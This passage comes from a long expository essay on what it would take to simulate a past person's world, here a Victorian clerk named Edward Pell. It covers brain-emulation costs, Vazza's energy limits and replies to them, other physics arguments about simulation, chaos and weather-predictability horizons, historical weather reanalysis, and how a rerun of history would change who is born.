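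A 2023 Wellcome Trust report, cited in Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer*, estimated that mapping a whole mouse brain would cost $200–300 million for imaging and another $7–21 billion for checking by hand. Better software should reduce the cost of checking substantially. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the latest AI tools have cut key tracing errors at least tenfold.

A connectome is also only the start of a working model. Simulated worms with simulated bodies can reproduce particular behaviours, but Stephen Larson of the OpenWorm project told Carlsmith in 2020 that no model captured even half of what the worm's nervous system does. Zanichelli and colleagues describe models of the entire fly brain that have correctly predicted how neurons respond during feeding and grooming. Other researchers have run simulations of nearly human size on large clusters of graphics chips, but these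 use simplified neurons that aren't copied from any person's brain, and their purpose is to test whether the hardware can handle that scale.

In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom thought that a lack of computing power or of money for scanning was most likely to hold the field back. By 2025 the main hardware limits on simulating mammal brains were memory and communication between chips, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. They estimate that a simple model of a mouse brain needs around 10¹⁴ operations per second, which a single top graphics chip can supply. But the model also needs one to two terabytes of memory, and the chip has only 288 gigabytes.

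They consider the shortage of data more fundamental. A connectome shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly each affects the others, and most connectomes lack the molecular detail that would help researchers work this out. No one has yet recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once. Maps of wiring and recordings of activity rarely come from the same individual, and most models leave out the chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons behave. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes a human emulation as probably a few decades away. Even then, researchers would need a preserved brain to slice up and scan, and nobody preserved Pell's.

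### What the four standards cost

A believable simulation of Pell needs a human mind, but it doesn't have to be his, so nobody has to scan his brain. If Moravec or Bostrom is right about how much computing a brain requires, a present-day supercomputer has enough raw speed to run one such person, but we don't have the program. Simulating his surroundings would take more computing, though Sandberg and Bostrom expect it to add little compared with his brain.

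A typical simulation takes about as much computing per person but needs many people. Bostrom mentions a design by Eric Drexler for a computer the size of a sugar cube, not counting its cooling and power supply, that would perform 10²¹ instructions per second. At Moravec's rate it could run ten million people, about four times the population of Pell's London. At Bostrom's highest rate it could run 10,000, which is still a sizable sample of clerks. For anyone with such a machine, getting details about wages and widowers right would be harder than running the simulation.

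Record-matching is different because the simulator may have to try many Pells before one writes the right letters. Suppose the simulated Pell is so like the real one that each character he writes has an even chance of being correct. His six letters contain about 10,000 characters, so the chance of getting all of them right is one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, a number with about 3,000 digits. The planetary computer would have simulated fewer than 10³⁷ lives if it had been running since the Big Bang at Moravec's rate. Simply rerunning Pell until the letters match is therefore hopeless on any computer.

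The operator could do far better by saving the simulation after every correct character. Whenever Pell wrote a wrong one, the operator would go back to the last save and try again with slightly different noise in Pell's brain. If each character had an even chance of being right, this would take about two tries per character, or 20,000 short tries for all six letters. But Pell might write the right letter in May after privately resolving never to write to his mother again. That would make the June letter almost impossible, and the operator would have to go back to May or earlier. The amount of computing needed for record-matching depends mainly on how often this happens, and no one has a good estimate.

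The computing needed for one run of an exact simulation of Pell depends on which details determined what he thought and did. If simulating his synapses were enough, an exact Pell would take no more computing than a believable one built at the same level of detail. If every molecule mattered, the planetary computer would need about 500 years to simulate his 50-year life, and its operator would first have to find out where about 10²⁵ molecules were at the start of that life.

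## How much of the world must be simulated for people inside to notice nothing?

Simulated people need surroundings as well as brains. Bostrom argues that the surroundings would take less computing than the brains, even though the Earth contains vastly more matter, because they only have to seem real to the people in them. He estimates that human senses can take in at most about 10⁸ bits per second. Ten billion people would therefore receive 10¹⁸ bits per second between them, while simulating their brains would take at least 10²⁴ operations per second, even at Moravec's rate. The sensory figure leaves out the computing needed to work out which bits to send, which is the difficult part.

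Bostrom's scheme saves computing on everything that nobody examines. The simulator can leave out the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior. It can store a star as a compressed description of the few properties that people can detect from Earth or from a spacecraft. Furniture and other large objects in inhabited places may need to exist all the time, but the simulator can usually fill in their microscopic details when somebody looks. It must give Edward Pell's desk a colour, a weight and perhaps a scratch or two, but it can leave out the wood cells until someone puts a shaving under a microscope. In his FAQ, Bostrom compares this to computer games that draw only what the player can see and create new terrain as the player reaches it.

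The simulator therefore has to know when somebody is about to look. Bostrom assumes that it could follow everyone's beliefs in detail, and perhaps anticipate where they will look. If it caught a mistake at once, it could edit brains or rerun a few seconds with little extra computing. Rerunning ten seconds once per simulated day, for example, would add about 0.01 per cent. A mistake discovered later would be harder to repair. If an astronomer had already published an impossible observation, the simulator would have to edit her readers' brains and notebooks too, or rerun everything since the observation.

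### Events that nobody watched

Events often leave traces even when nobody sees them. A large volcanic eruption can cause trees in Ireland and Siberia to grow narrow rings in the same year. If the simulator invents a tree's rings only when someone cuts the tree down, those rings have to agree with the rings of trees thousands of miles away, with the ice in Greenland and with any surviving chronicles. The simulator therefore needs at least a rough history of the weather, even for forests with nobody in them.

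Microscopic events can leave traces too. In 1896 the French physicist Henri Becquerel put a wrapped photographic plate in a drawer with uranium salts, and when he developed it a few days later he found an image. Radiation from a huge number of uranium atoms had produced it, and nobody had watched any of them. A simulator could still leave out the atoms, but it would have to record what was in the drawer and for how long. When Becquerel went to develop the plate, the simulator could calculate how dark the image should be on average and add random grain. This grain would not match the grain on the real plate, but the simulated Becquerel would have no way of knowing.

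The simulator's task is harder when two instruments record the same events. Some radioactive atoms emit two gamma rays at almost the same moment. Suppose two sealed detectors, on opposite sides of a sample of these atoms, log the time of every hit for a month, and one laboratory reads the first log a year before another reads the second. The simulator can wait until the first log is opened to invent its times, but it must then store them, because many of the times in the second log have to match. The simulator's work depends on how many events people read about, which may be far fewer than the number of atoms.

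Bostrom makes an exception for devices that use unobserved microscopic events to produce results people can check. His main example is a computer. Nobody watches the electrons in a chip that spends a week searching for the prime factors of a long number, but anyone can multiply the factors afterwards and detect an invented answer. If somebody in the simulation made the number by multiplying two primes, the simulator could look up the primes in that person's files. Otherwise it has to do the search itself.

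Bostrom therefore suggests that the simulation may need to represent every computer continuously, down to its individual logic elements, the tiny switches that carry out each step. If the simulated world had ten million copies of the Fugaku supercomputer and each of their operations took 100,000 switchings, simulating those switchings would take about 4 × 10²⁹ steps per second, less than a trillionth of what Bostrom's planetary computer could perform.

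A large quantum computer would be more of a problem. It could factor numbers in far fewer steps than an ordinary computer using the best known method, and people could check its answers just as easily. The simulator would need a quantum computer of its own, or would have to prevent its people from building large ones. This problem doesn't arise in Pell's London, which has no computers of either kind.

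### Vazza's three simulations

The astrophysicist Franco Vazza calculates how much energy it would take to simulate the visible universe, the Earth, and a less detailed version of the Earth (*Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, 2025). He concludes that no universe with our physics could be simulating ours, whatever its technology.

His calculation combines two physical limits. The Bekenstein bound, named after the physicist Jacob Bekenstein, is the most information that a region of radius R and total energy E can hold. In bits, it is

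I_max = 2πER / (ħc ln 2)

where c is the speed of light and ħ is the reduced Planck constant, which sets the scale of quantum effects. E includes the energy equivalent of the region's mass, given by Einstein's E = mc².

The other limit is the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, usually called Landauer's limit after the physicist Rolf Landauer. Erasing a bit turns two possible states into one, and the laws of thermodynamics require the computer to give off heat when it does this. The minimum is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. Vazza assumes a temperature of 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, that of the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang. The minimum is then about 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁶ erg per bit (an erg is a ten-millionth of a joule).

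For the visible universe, the bound is about 3.5 × 10¹²⁴ bits, and encoding that many would take 8.9 × 10¹⁰⁸ erg. The visible universe contains only 2.7 × 10⁷⁸ erg, including all its mass, which is too little by a factor of more than 10³⁰. Bostrom had already written in 2003 that simulating the whole universe down to the quantum level was "obviously infeasible" without radically new physics.

For the Earth, the bound is 9.8 × 10⁷⁴ bits and the energy is about 2.6 × 10⁵⁹ erg. Producing that much would mean converting about 140,000 stars like the Sun entirely into energy. Vazza adds that the simulator would need roughly the same amount again at every time step.

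Vazza then allows the simulator to leave out anything smaller than experiments have probed. The higher a particle's energy, the shorter its wavelength, so the most energetic particles that people detect determine how much detail the simulation needs. The Large Hadron Collider probes distances of about 10⁻¹⁶ centimetres, but only inside its 27-kilometre ring. Cosmic rays reach much higher energies, but the atmosphere stops them. He therefore uses neutrinos, which interact so weakly with matter that they can pass through the planet. Detectors have recorded neutrinos with energies up to about 10¹⁷ electronvolts, which corresponds to a wavelength of 1.2 × 10⁻²¹ centimetres.

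At this resolution, Vazza estimates that simulating the Earth would take 1.65 × 10⁵¹ bits and 4.3 × 10³⁵ erg. The Sun gives off that much energy in about two minutes, and he accepts that an advanced civilisation might be able to supply it. However, he thinks the simulation would run far too slowly. Light takes about 4 × 10⁻³² seconds to travel one neutrino wavelength, so he requires the simulator to update every bit more than 10³¹ times per simulated second.

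For the fastest possible computer, he imagines a black hole just large enough to hold the bits. It would be about a nanometre in radius, and its operator would, in theory, read the results from the faint radiation it gives off. Depending on its temperature, it could perform between 8 × 10¹⁵ and 5.6 × 10¹⁷ operations per second on each bit. It would then take between 1.3 million and 100 million years to simulate one second. (Vazza gives the lower figure as 14 million years, a mistake in converting from seconds.)

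He considers several ways around this. Splitting the work among more processors doesn't help, because the black hole's total energy limits the total number of operations. Quantum computers are subject to the same limits. The simulator might use a much longer time step of 10⁻²⁰ seconds, about the shortest interval anyone has measured. Even then, the black hole could need nearly three hours to simulate one second, and as much power as a bright quasar.

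### Counting atoms: the author's own check

The Bekenstein bound is a maximum, and the Earth holds far less information than that. The Earth contains about 10⁵⁰ atoms, and describing the state of each might take a few bits, or perhaps ten, judging by the measured entropy of ordinary solids and liquids. The total is roughly 10⁵¹ bits, about a trillion-trillionth of Vazza's figure for the Earth in full detail. Erasing that many bits at 2.7 degrees above absolute zero takes 2.6 × 10³⁵ erg, about as much energy as the Sun emits in a minute.

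This is close to Vazza's figure for the low-resolution Earth, but only by coincidence. To get his figure, he multiplies the bound by the Planck area, the smallest area thought to have physical meaning, and divides by the square of the neutrino's wavelength. But the formula for the bound doesn't contain the Planck area, so it is unclear why the bound should shrink in this proportion. He also cites the holographic principle, which allows about one bit for each Planck area of a region's surface. Allowing one bit for each area equal to the neutrino's wavelength squared would instead give 3 × 10⁶⁰ bits, about two billion times his figure.

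A minute of the Sun's output would also power only one full update. Chemists who simulate the motion of atoms typically use time steps of about 10⁻¹⁵ seconds. If every update erased every bit, simulating one second would take the Sun's whole output for about two billion years. A reversible computer, which keeps enough information to undo each step, could use much less energy, though Vazza notes that correcting errors still requires some erasure. An ordinary computer powered by one star could not sustain an atom-by-atom simulation of Earth, even if the simulation did not have to account for neutrino detections.

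### Does anyone need the whole planet?

In his FAQ, Bostrom responds that critiques like Vazza's "miss the point" because they assume a "fully comprehensive" simulation. This is a fair answer to Vazza's first two cases. The third isn't fully comprehensive, because it omits everything smaller than the neutrino's wavelength, but it still simulates the planet's entire volume all the time, including the interior that Bostrom would leave out.

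Edge and Brown (2026) published a commentary on Vazza's paper in the same journal. In an essay about it, *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, they argue that Vazza calculates the resources needed to simulate physics, but Bostrom's argument only requires simulating experience. A game designer can make a virtual car crash into a wall without simulating the wall's molecules. Similarly, they argue, an experiment in a simulation only has to give the right result when somebody checks it.

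This is a strong reply to the neutrino argument. A neutrino detector records flashes of light in ice or water. The simulator could add suitable flashes to the data without following any particle through the Earth, and could ignore the neutrinos that nobody detects. In a footnote, Vazza grants that the simulator could keep astrophysicists busy with fake data with a modest amount of extra computation. He doesn't explain why it couldn't do the same for neutrino physicists.

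The neutrino requirement also applies only to people with neutrino detectors, which nobody in Pell's London had. A good microscope of his time could show details about half a thousandth of a millimetre across. Dividing the whole Earth into cubes that size gives about 10⁴⁰ of them, less than a hundred-billionth of the number of bits in Vazza's low-resolution Earth. Londoners would only put a tiny fraction of those cubes under a microscope.

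Cannon (2025), in *Vazza Overstates Constraints on the Simulation*, accepts Vazza's physics and mathematics without checking them closely, but questions his assumptions. He argues that nobody knows how detailed a simulation must be to produce experiences, and that the simulator could fill in the rest on demand. He adds that correcting errors in a reversible computer might take much less energy than Vazza supposes. His claim that our own world is "proof of concept" is weaker. He reasons that something evidently has enough energy to run the world we experience. But if our world isn't a simulation, no energy is needed to compute it.

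Vazza accepts that there may be no physical obstacle to simulating one person's brain and feeding it a detailed hallucination. He thinks the difficulty comes when several people share a world. He says in his conclusion that keeping their experiences consistent requires a model of the world, which "quickly escalates" into a model of the Earth down to very small scales once people do physics experiments. Edge and Brown object that he asserts this step without arguing for it.

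They are right that he leaves a gap. To keep a shared world consistent, the simulator has to store what people have observed and make later observations agree. At Bostrom's maximum rate, everything that ten billion people sensed in a century would come to about 3 × 10²⁷ bits, which is tiny compared with Vazza's 10⁵¹. Storing these observations is easier than making each new detail fit all the earlier ones, including patterns that nobody has noticed yet but that a scientist might find by comparing thousands of tree-ring records. Neither side has estimated how much computing this would take.

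Edge and Brown also mention research suggesting that people perceive the world and make decisions at about 10 bits per second. This low rate may help explain why people miss so much of what is in front of them, but it is weak evidence of how much computing their thoughts require.

Vazza's limits would not apply to simulators whose universe had very different physics. He tried a million random combinations of physical constants and found some that would make it possible to simulate a low-resolution Earth, though he doesn't know whether life could exist in such universes. Bostrom argues that even if simulators could run fully detailed worlds, we would be unlikely to live in one, since the same computing power could run many more simplified ones.

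### Other arguments from physics

Some arguments concern whether a computer could reproduce our physics at all. An exact description of 300 quantum particles, each with two possible states, can require 2³⁰⁰ numbers, more than there are atoms in the visible universe. Physicists often avoid this problem with quantum Monte Carlo, which takes a random sample of the possible configurations and gives each a weight. It works well when none of the weights are negative. If some are negative or complex, the weights largely cancel out, and the number of samples needed usually grows exponentially with the size of the system. Physicists call this the sign problem.

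In *Quantized gravitational responses and the sign problem*, Ringel and Kovrizhin (2017) show that for some systems no local change in the mathematical description can remove the sign problem. Their main example is a fractional quantum Hall system, a thin layer of matter in a strong magnetic field in which waves along each edge travel in only one direction. They prove that if all the weights were zero or positive, each wave would need a partner travelling the other way along the same edge. There are no such partners, so some weights must be negative or complex.

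Ringel and Kovrizhin rule out only one family of methods. They don't address non-local approaches, and their result leaves open the use of quantum computers, so it doesn't prove that we aren't living in a simulation, although some journalists reported that it did. Bostrom makes the same point about quantum computers and adds that simulators could fake the readings. Anyone inside would struggle to detect the fakes if nobody there could calculate the correct readings.

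Beane, Davoudi and Savage (2012), in *Constraints on the Universe as a Numerical Simulation*, look for evidence that we are simulated. They suppose that the simulators divide space and time into a cubic grid, as physicists do when they simulate the particles inside atomic nuclei. Cosmic-ray protons with energies above about 5 × 10¹⁹ electronvolts should lose energy by colliding with radiation left over from the Big Bang, which produces a cut-off in the energies we observe. On a grid, this cut-off would depend on the protons' direction of travel (*The Search for Technosignatures*, 2026). From the observed cut-off, Beane and colleagues calculate that the spacing of any such grid must be less than about 2 × 10⁻²⁵ centimetres.

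It would be striking to find that the cut-off varied in this way, but we would learn little from failing to find it. Bostrom points out that physicists already use improved grid methods that remove such traces, and that a uniform grid covering the whole universe would waste an enormous amount of computing. In *Your yearly dose of is-the-universe-a-simulation*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson rejects a related claim that a discrete simulation could not reproduce the smooth symmetries of known physics. He thinks the better objection to the simulation hypothesis is that nobody can falsify it.

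In *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* (2025), Faizal, Krauss and colleagues argue from mathematical logic that the universe cannot be a simulation. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of axioms powerful enough for arithmetic, and simple enough for a computer to list, leaves some true statements unprovable. Faizal and colleagues apply this to a future theory of quantum gravity and conclude that no algorithm could capture every physical truth. They propose that nature also contains a non-algorithmic "truth predicate" that settles the truths no algorithm can prove. They conclude that a simulation would leave these truths out, since any simulation is an algorithm.

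Redden (2025), in *Provability vs. Execution*, replies that Faizal and colleagues confuse proving facts about a system with running it. In Conway's Game of Life, simple rules turn the squares of a grid on and off. Any computer can work out the next step, even though no algorithm can determine, for every starting pattern, whether it will eventually settle down. To show that simulation is impossible, Faizal and colleagues would need evidence that some natural process produces results that no computer can compute. Redden's paper is an independent personal project, but the distinction is standard and answers the argument from Gödel.

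Their conclusion otherwise rests on the truth predicate, which they assume to be beyond any algorithm. They also appeal to an argument by the philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose that human understanding goes beyond computation. In *On whether we're living in a simulation*, Aaronson disagrees with Penrose and thinks known physics suggests that a computer could simulate the universe. Even if Faizal and colleagues were right about quantum gravity, a believable simulation could still leave out the truths they have in mind, such as the exact microscopic state of a black hole, because nobody inside could check them.

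## Does chaos rule out replaying the past exactly?

A simulation that started with nearly everything right about the world on 1 January 1850 would still get much of 1851 wrong, because parts of the world, above all the weather, are chaotic, and small errors in them grow. Before long, the simulated storms would arrive on the wrong days, and simulated Londoners would stay in on days when the real ones had gone out.

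### How much time a better measurement buys

Call the error at the start δ, and let Δ be the largest error that would still leave the simulation useful. The Lyapunov exponent, λ, is the average rate at which nearby states move apart, so after a time t the error has grown to about δe^(λt). It reaches Δ after a time

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

T is the predictability horizon. If errors double every two days, λ is about 0.35 per day, and each halving of the starting error adds two days to T. A thousandfold better measurement is about ten halvings, so it adds about 20 days. Another thousandfold improvement, which would presumably be much harder, adds only 20 more. For a simulation to stay accurate enough for a year, its starting error would have to be about 10⁵⁵ times smaller than the error you can tolerate. For a simulation running from 1850 to the present, that factor would have nearly 10,000 digits.

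Heninger and Johnson base their claim that superintelligence is not omniscience mainly on this logarithm. They argue that more intelligence can reduce the starting error but can't remove it. Instruments have finite precision, computers round their results, and no system is completely isolated from outside forces. Heat also jostles atoms at random, and Heisenberg's uncertainty principle limits how precisely anyone can know both where a particle is and how it is moving. Chaos can enlarge even these tiny uncertainties until they have visible effects.

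*AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), a companion page from AI Impacts, illustrates this with three games. Almost every child learns to force a draw at noughts and crosses, so a superintelligence could do no better. At chess, the best machine has beaten the best human since 1997. At pinball, neither a human nor a superintelligence could plan a shot if the ball will bounce more than a few times before it comes back. A superintelligence could still outscore a human by reacting faster or by keeping the ball away from the most chaotic parts of the table.

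The argument is strongest where errors grow quickly. Planetary orbits are chaotic too, but their errors take millions of years to grow much, which is why Laplace's favourite examples came from astronomy.

### Why the gain may run out

The formula assumes that small errors grow at the same rate as large ones. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that small errors in the atmosphere grow faster. Palmer explains his reasoning in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (2024). Errors in the position of a large low-pressure system double about every three days. Errors in the individual clouds inside it double sooner, and errors in the small eddies inside the clouds sooner still. An error in an eddy soon spreads to the cloud around it, and eventually to the whole low-pressure system.

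Palmer imagines a weather model that divides the atmosphere into boxes and can forecast storms seven days ahead. Halving the width of the boxes lets the model follow smaller features. But if errors in those features double twice as fast, the finer model gains only half as much time again, or three and a half days. The next halving gains one and three-quarter days. The total is

7 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ...) = 14 days

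so no amount of refinement gets past two weeks. In this case a thousandfold improvement late in the series buys a few minutes where the simple formula promises 20 days.

Palmer calls this the real butterfly effect, to distinguish it from the ordinary chaos of a simpler, three-equation model that Lorenz published in 1963. You can predict the 1963 model as far ahead as you like by making the starting error small enough, but for the 1969 model the error would have to be exactly zero.

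Nobody has proved that the equations of fluid motion behave like this. Palmer, Döring and Seregin (2014), in *The real butterfly effect*, say that simulations and forecasts suggest they do, at least for errors that are small compared with weather systems but large compared with the scales at which viscosity smooths out the air's motion. They add that the effect comes and goes, and that forecasters can detect in advance when it is likely to matter.

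The claim about the butterfly itself is more doubtful. Pielke, Shen and Zeng conclude in Physics Today's *butterfly effects*, a reply to Palmer, that a butterfly in Brazil can't cause a tornado in Texas, because molecular friction dominates at such a small scale. They may be right, but that would help a simulator very little. Nobody recorded the position of every cloud in 1850, and errors as large as a cloud are too large for friction to remove.

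### Has anyone beaten the two-week limit?

The two-week figure is older than Lorenz's paper. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace it to Charney and colleagues, who found in 1966 that errors in an early model of the atmosphere doubled every five days. More recent estimates are slightly longer. One study found that reducing today's starting errors tenfold would extend useful forecasts to about 15 days outside the tropics. In more detailed simulations started from almost identical states, errors stopped growing after about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

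Vonich and Hakim used GraphCast, a machine-learning forecasting model trained on weather from 1979 to 2015, and ran it from 732 starting times in 2020. For each one, they compared the forecast with the actual weather, calculated which small changes to the starting state would reduce the error, and reran the forecast with those changes. They repeated this many times, matching progressively longer stretches of weather. The changes were about as large as the ordinary errors in weather maps.

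After ten days, the forecasts from the adjusted starting states had 86 per cent less error than the originals. For 61 of the starting times, Vonich and Hakim extended the matching to 32 days. The resulting forecasts of large-scale pressure patterns remained useful, by the usual threshold, for 27.5 days and measurably better than the unadjusted ones for 33 days.

This method requires knowing the later weather, so a forecaster can't use it, but a simulator of the past knows some of that weather. If there is a starting state that leads to the right weather for a month, perhaps the simulator could find one for January 1850 and then reproduce the month with little extra work.

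To forecast much beyond two weeks, Vonich and Hakim had to use arithmetic with about 16 significant digits instead of seven, because longer forecasts needed increasingly fine adjustments to the starting state. No thermometer is that precise. They could find those digits only because they had complete global maps of the later weather at six-hour intervals. They were reproducing a month they already knew, and nobody has such maps for 1850.

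The adjustments may have corrected faults in GraphCast as well as errors in the weather maps. When Vonich and Hakim put the adjusted starting states into Pangu-Weather, a different machine-learning model, the error after four days fell by 21 per cent, compared with 62 per cent in GraphCast. Some of the Pangu-Weather forecasts got worse.

Errors in such models may also not grow as they do in the real atmosphere. In 2023 Tobias Selz and George Craig took two slightly different starting states and made the difference between them a thousand times smaller. According to Palmer, the difference then grew very rapidly in a physics-based model, as expected from Lorenz's argument, but not in Pangu-Weather. Palmer thinks Pangu-Weather never learned this rapid growth because its training data couldn't show it. Weather observations are typically tens of kilometres apart, so when a forecast starts, kilometre-scale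 errors are already nearly as large as they can get.

Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) report in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* that four newer machine-learning models, which produce a range of possible forecasts, also reproduce the rapid early growth of small errors poorly. The evidence is limited because it comes from a single starting date. In addition, at the smallest scale they plotted over time, about 400 kilometres, three of the models started with errors already about as large as they could get. Only NeuralGCM started with errors small enough to test, and those errors did not grow as expected.

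In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for both the missing butterfly effect and the surprising accuracy of these models. They trained neural networks on a simplified atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. In networks trained on all the variables at very short intervals, errors grew quickly, as they do in the simplified atmosphere itself. Networks trained only on the slow variables learned a smoother system, with a Lyapunov exponent about one-eighth of the true value, but they predicted the slow variables better. They had learned the average effect of the fast variables without tracking them.

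The same trade-off appeared in Pangu-Weather, which has versions that step forward by different amounts of time. The version with 24-hour steps gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days but had no butterfly effect. With one-hour steps, small errors grew much more realistically, but forecasts were useful for only two days.

Vonich and Hakim take their result as a sign that the large patterns in the atmosphere depend only weakly on the small ones. If so, the absence of a butterfly effect in these models may not be a defect. They may be right, and they did check their forecasts against real weather. But the version of GraphCast they used represents nothing smaller than about a hundred kilometres, so their result can't establish what happens to errors in clouds. Running the adjusted starting states in a physics-based model would be a better test, as they suggest themselves. Even if they are right, replaying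 the years over which Edward Pell wrote his letters would require far more than a month of large-scale weather.

### Running time backwards

A simulator could measure the world today and calculate backwards, rather than guess the state of the world in 1850. Moravec's archaeologists would do something like this.

Without friction, calculating backward would be exactly as unstable as forecasting. Chaos in a frictionless system makes some errors grow and others shrink, much as rolling out dough makes it longer in one direction and thinner in another. For every rate of growth there is an equal rate of shrinking, and reversing time swaps the two, so the horizon is the same in both directions. Vastola concludes that a Laplace's demon with slightly inexact data could see only the recent past and the near future clearly.

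Friction and similar processes make retrodiction harder because they erase differences. Suppose Pell's landlady pours two cups of tea at eight in the morning, one 60 degrees hotter than the other, and leaves them to cool. If the difference shrinks by nearly two-thirds every half-hour, it is a fiftieth of a degree by noon and about a ten-millionth by six in the evening. Predicting the temperature at six is easy, since both cups will be as warm as the room. Working out at six which cup had been hotter requires an extraordinarily good thermometer, because a tiny error in the reading becomes a huge error in the estimate of the morning temperatures. Small patterns vanish first because, as Hassanzadeh and colleagues explain, the rate at which heat evens out depends on the square of the scale. A ripple of warmth half as wide fades four times as fast.

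In a system with both chaos and friction, the errors that shrink fastest going forwards grow fastest going backwards. In Lorenz's 1963 model run forwards, some errors grow at a rate of 0.91 per unit of time, while others shrink at 14.57. When the model is run backwards, the errors that shrank now grow at 14.57, 16 times the forward growth rate. By the horizon formula, measurements good enough to predict 16 days ahead would let you reconstruct only one day back. The backward calculation also soon produces states that never occur in the real system. Hassanzadeh and colleagues expect both problems in the atmosphere too, because friction acts most strongly on its smallest motions.

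Neural networks trained to produce yesterday's weather from today's gave useful results for 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future for similar networks trained to forecast. The backward networks estimate which realistic weather most plausibly led to today's, rather than reversing the laws of physics. This works for large patterns but doesn't recover the details that friction removed, and a week is a small part of the time back to 1850.

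Strictly speaking, friction doesn't destroy information. The energy of a dying gust goes into the random motion of air molecules, which in principle still carry traces of the gust. A simulator who knew the state of every molecule would face only ordinary chaos. But collisions between molecules amplify errors enormously in far less than a second, so tracking the molecules wouldn't help much.

Vastola mentions an apparent way around chaos. In quantum mechanics, the wave function describes a system completely, and small errors in it don't grow under the equation that governs it. A demon that knew the universe's wave function approximately could therefore calculate its past and future with the same accuracy. But nobody can observe a wave function directly. A demon inside the universe would have to make measurements, as we do, which reveal only part of the wave function and disturb it.

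### Observations along the way

All these horizons apply to a simulator that gets information at only one moment. New observations can correct a simulation before its errors grow too large. The simulator needs a steady supply of these observations, and the minimum supply depends on how chaotic the system is.

The entropy rate of a chaotic system is the number of new bits per second that anyone needs to keep track of its actual path. Suppose you know a quantity to ten binary digits, and errors in it double every two days. After two days the last digit is worthless, so you need one new bit every two days to replace it. For a system that can go wrong in several independent ways, the rates add up. In most cases that interest physicists, the entropy rate in bits is

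h = (λ₁ + λ₂ + ...) / ln 2

where the sum includes only the Lyapunov exponents that are greater than zero. A thousand independent weather patterns whose errors double every two days would need 500 bits a day.

That is a small number. A barometer that reads to a tenth of a millibar over a range of 50 millibars has 500 possible readings, so each reading contains about nine bits, and 60 readings a day would contain more than 500. Those readings might still not be enough, because the entropy rate is only a minimum and the observations also have to bear on the simulation's errors. Much of each reading would repeat what the simulation had already predicted, and no number of barometers in London can correct an error over the Pacific.

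Meteorologists call this method data assimilation, and they have already applied it to Pell's lifetime. The Twentieth Century Reanalysis, a project of the American weather agency NOAA and the University of Colorado, reconstructs global weather. Despite the project's name, its third version, which Slivinski and colleagues described in 2019, starts in 1836. The only air measurements it uses are barometer readings taken near the surface by observatories, weather stations and ships, but it also takes sea temperature and the extent of sea ice as given.

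The project runs 80 simulated atmospheres side by side. After a few hours of simulated time, the program compares them with the surviving barometer readings and adjusts each one towards what the observers recorded, giving more weight to readings where the simulations disagree. It then runs them all until the next set of readings. Surface pressure is closely related to the winds above, so the program can infer much that nobody measured. *The Twentieth Century Reanalysis Project* (Compo and colleagues, 2011) tested an earlier version, which began in 1871, against independent weather-balloon measurements and found that its maps of the northern hemisphere outside the tropics were about as accurate as a modern three-day forecast.

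The spread among the 80 atmospheres also indicates how far to trust the result. They stay close together where there are plenty of readings, as in much of Europe, but diverge over the far southern oceans in 1850, where hardly anyone was taking readings. Each shows weather that could have happened there. Under the four standards, they are 80 record-matching reconstructions, because they fit the surviving barometer readings fairly well but differ from one another in much of the rest.

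Finding more records can improve such a reconstruction long after the event. Hawkins and colleagues (2023), in *Rescuing historical weather observations improves quantification of severe windstorm risks*, added pressure readings that had survived only on paper to a reconstruction of a violent storm that crossed Britain and Ireland in February 1903. The earlier reconstruction had represented the storm poorly, but the extra readings made it credible.

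Even where the records are good, the reanalysis describes the air only in blocks tens of kilometres wide. It might show that a depression crossed southern England on the day Pell wrote to his mother, but not whether he got wet on the way to the post. Working that out from physics alone would mean tracking individual showers and the eddies within them. These are vastly more numerous than depressions, and errors in tracking them grow much faster. Both facts raise the entropy rate, while the number of surviving observations stays the same.

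### A rerun with different people

If nobody corrects the simulation, the differences soon affect who is born. A man typically releases more than a hundred million sperm at once, no two of them genetically alike, and at most a few will fertilise an egg. Which one succeeds depends on small details of timing, position and movement. If a couple in the simulation go to bed a minute later than the real couple did, a different sperm will almost certainly fertilise the egg. The child will then be a genetic sibling of the real one, and may well be of the other sex.

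The philosopher Derek Parfit used this fact in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) to show that our choices affect which people will exist. He asks how many of us could claim that we would have been born even if railways and motor cars had never been invented. A change in the weather is also enough to change who is born. In a rerun from 1 January 1850, nearly all the world's weather would differ from the original within a few weeks. Rain would keep some couples indoors and delay others on the road, and everyone they dealt with would have a slightly different day. Any chaos inside people's brains would make the two histories diverge sooner.

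From about March 1850, then, nearly every conception in the simulation would produce a different child from the one born in real history. By census night, 30 March 1851, most of the babies under about four months old would be people who never really lived. Half a century later, so would most of the population, and by the 1960s everyone would be. A rerun that started in 1800 would not contain the real Edward Pell. His parents might still marry and have a son called Edward, but he would be a different person, as genetically distinct from the real Pell as a brother would be.

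The simulator could start after Pell's birth, or intervene to ensure that the right sperm reached the right egg. Intervening requires knowing which sperm was the right one, and a letter to his mother wouldn't reveal Pell's genes. The simulator would also have to do this for everyone else born during the simulation whom it wanted to keep.

### What chaos does to each standard

Chaos isn't a problem for a simulation that only has to be believable to the people inside it, because they can't compare it with the real past. The simulated weather of June 1850 could differ completely from the real weather without anyone inside noticing.

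A typical simulation is nearly as safe, since the statistics of a fairly simple chaotic system are often predictable even when its path isn't. But Heninger and Johnson warn that some chaotic systems can settle into several quite different patterns, depending on how they start, and that in others the statistics themselves change unpredictably. Human history may well be like this. If a simulation started in 1750, Napoleon would never be born, and by 1850 it might contain no clerks like Pell. A simulation meant to produce typical Victorian clerks should therefore start close to 1850 and be corrected if its statistics begin to drift.

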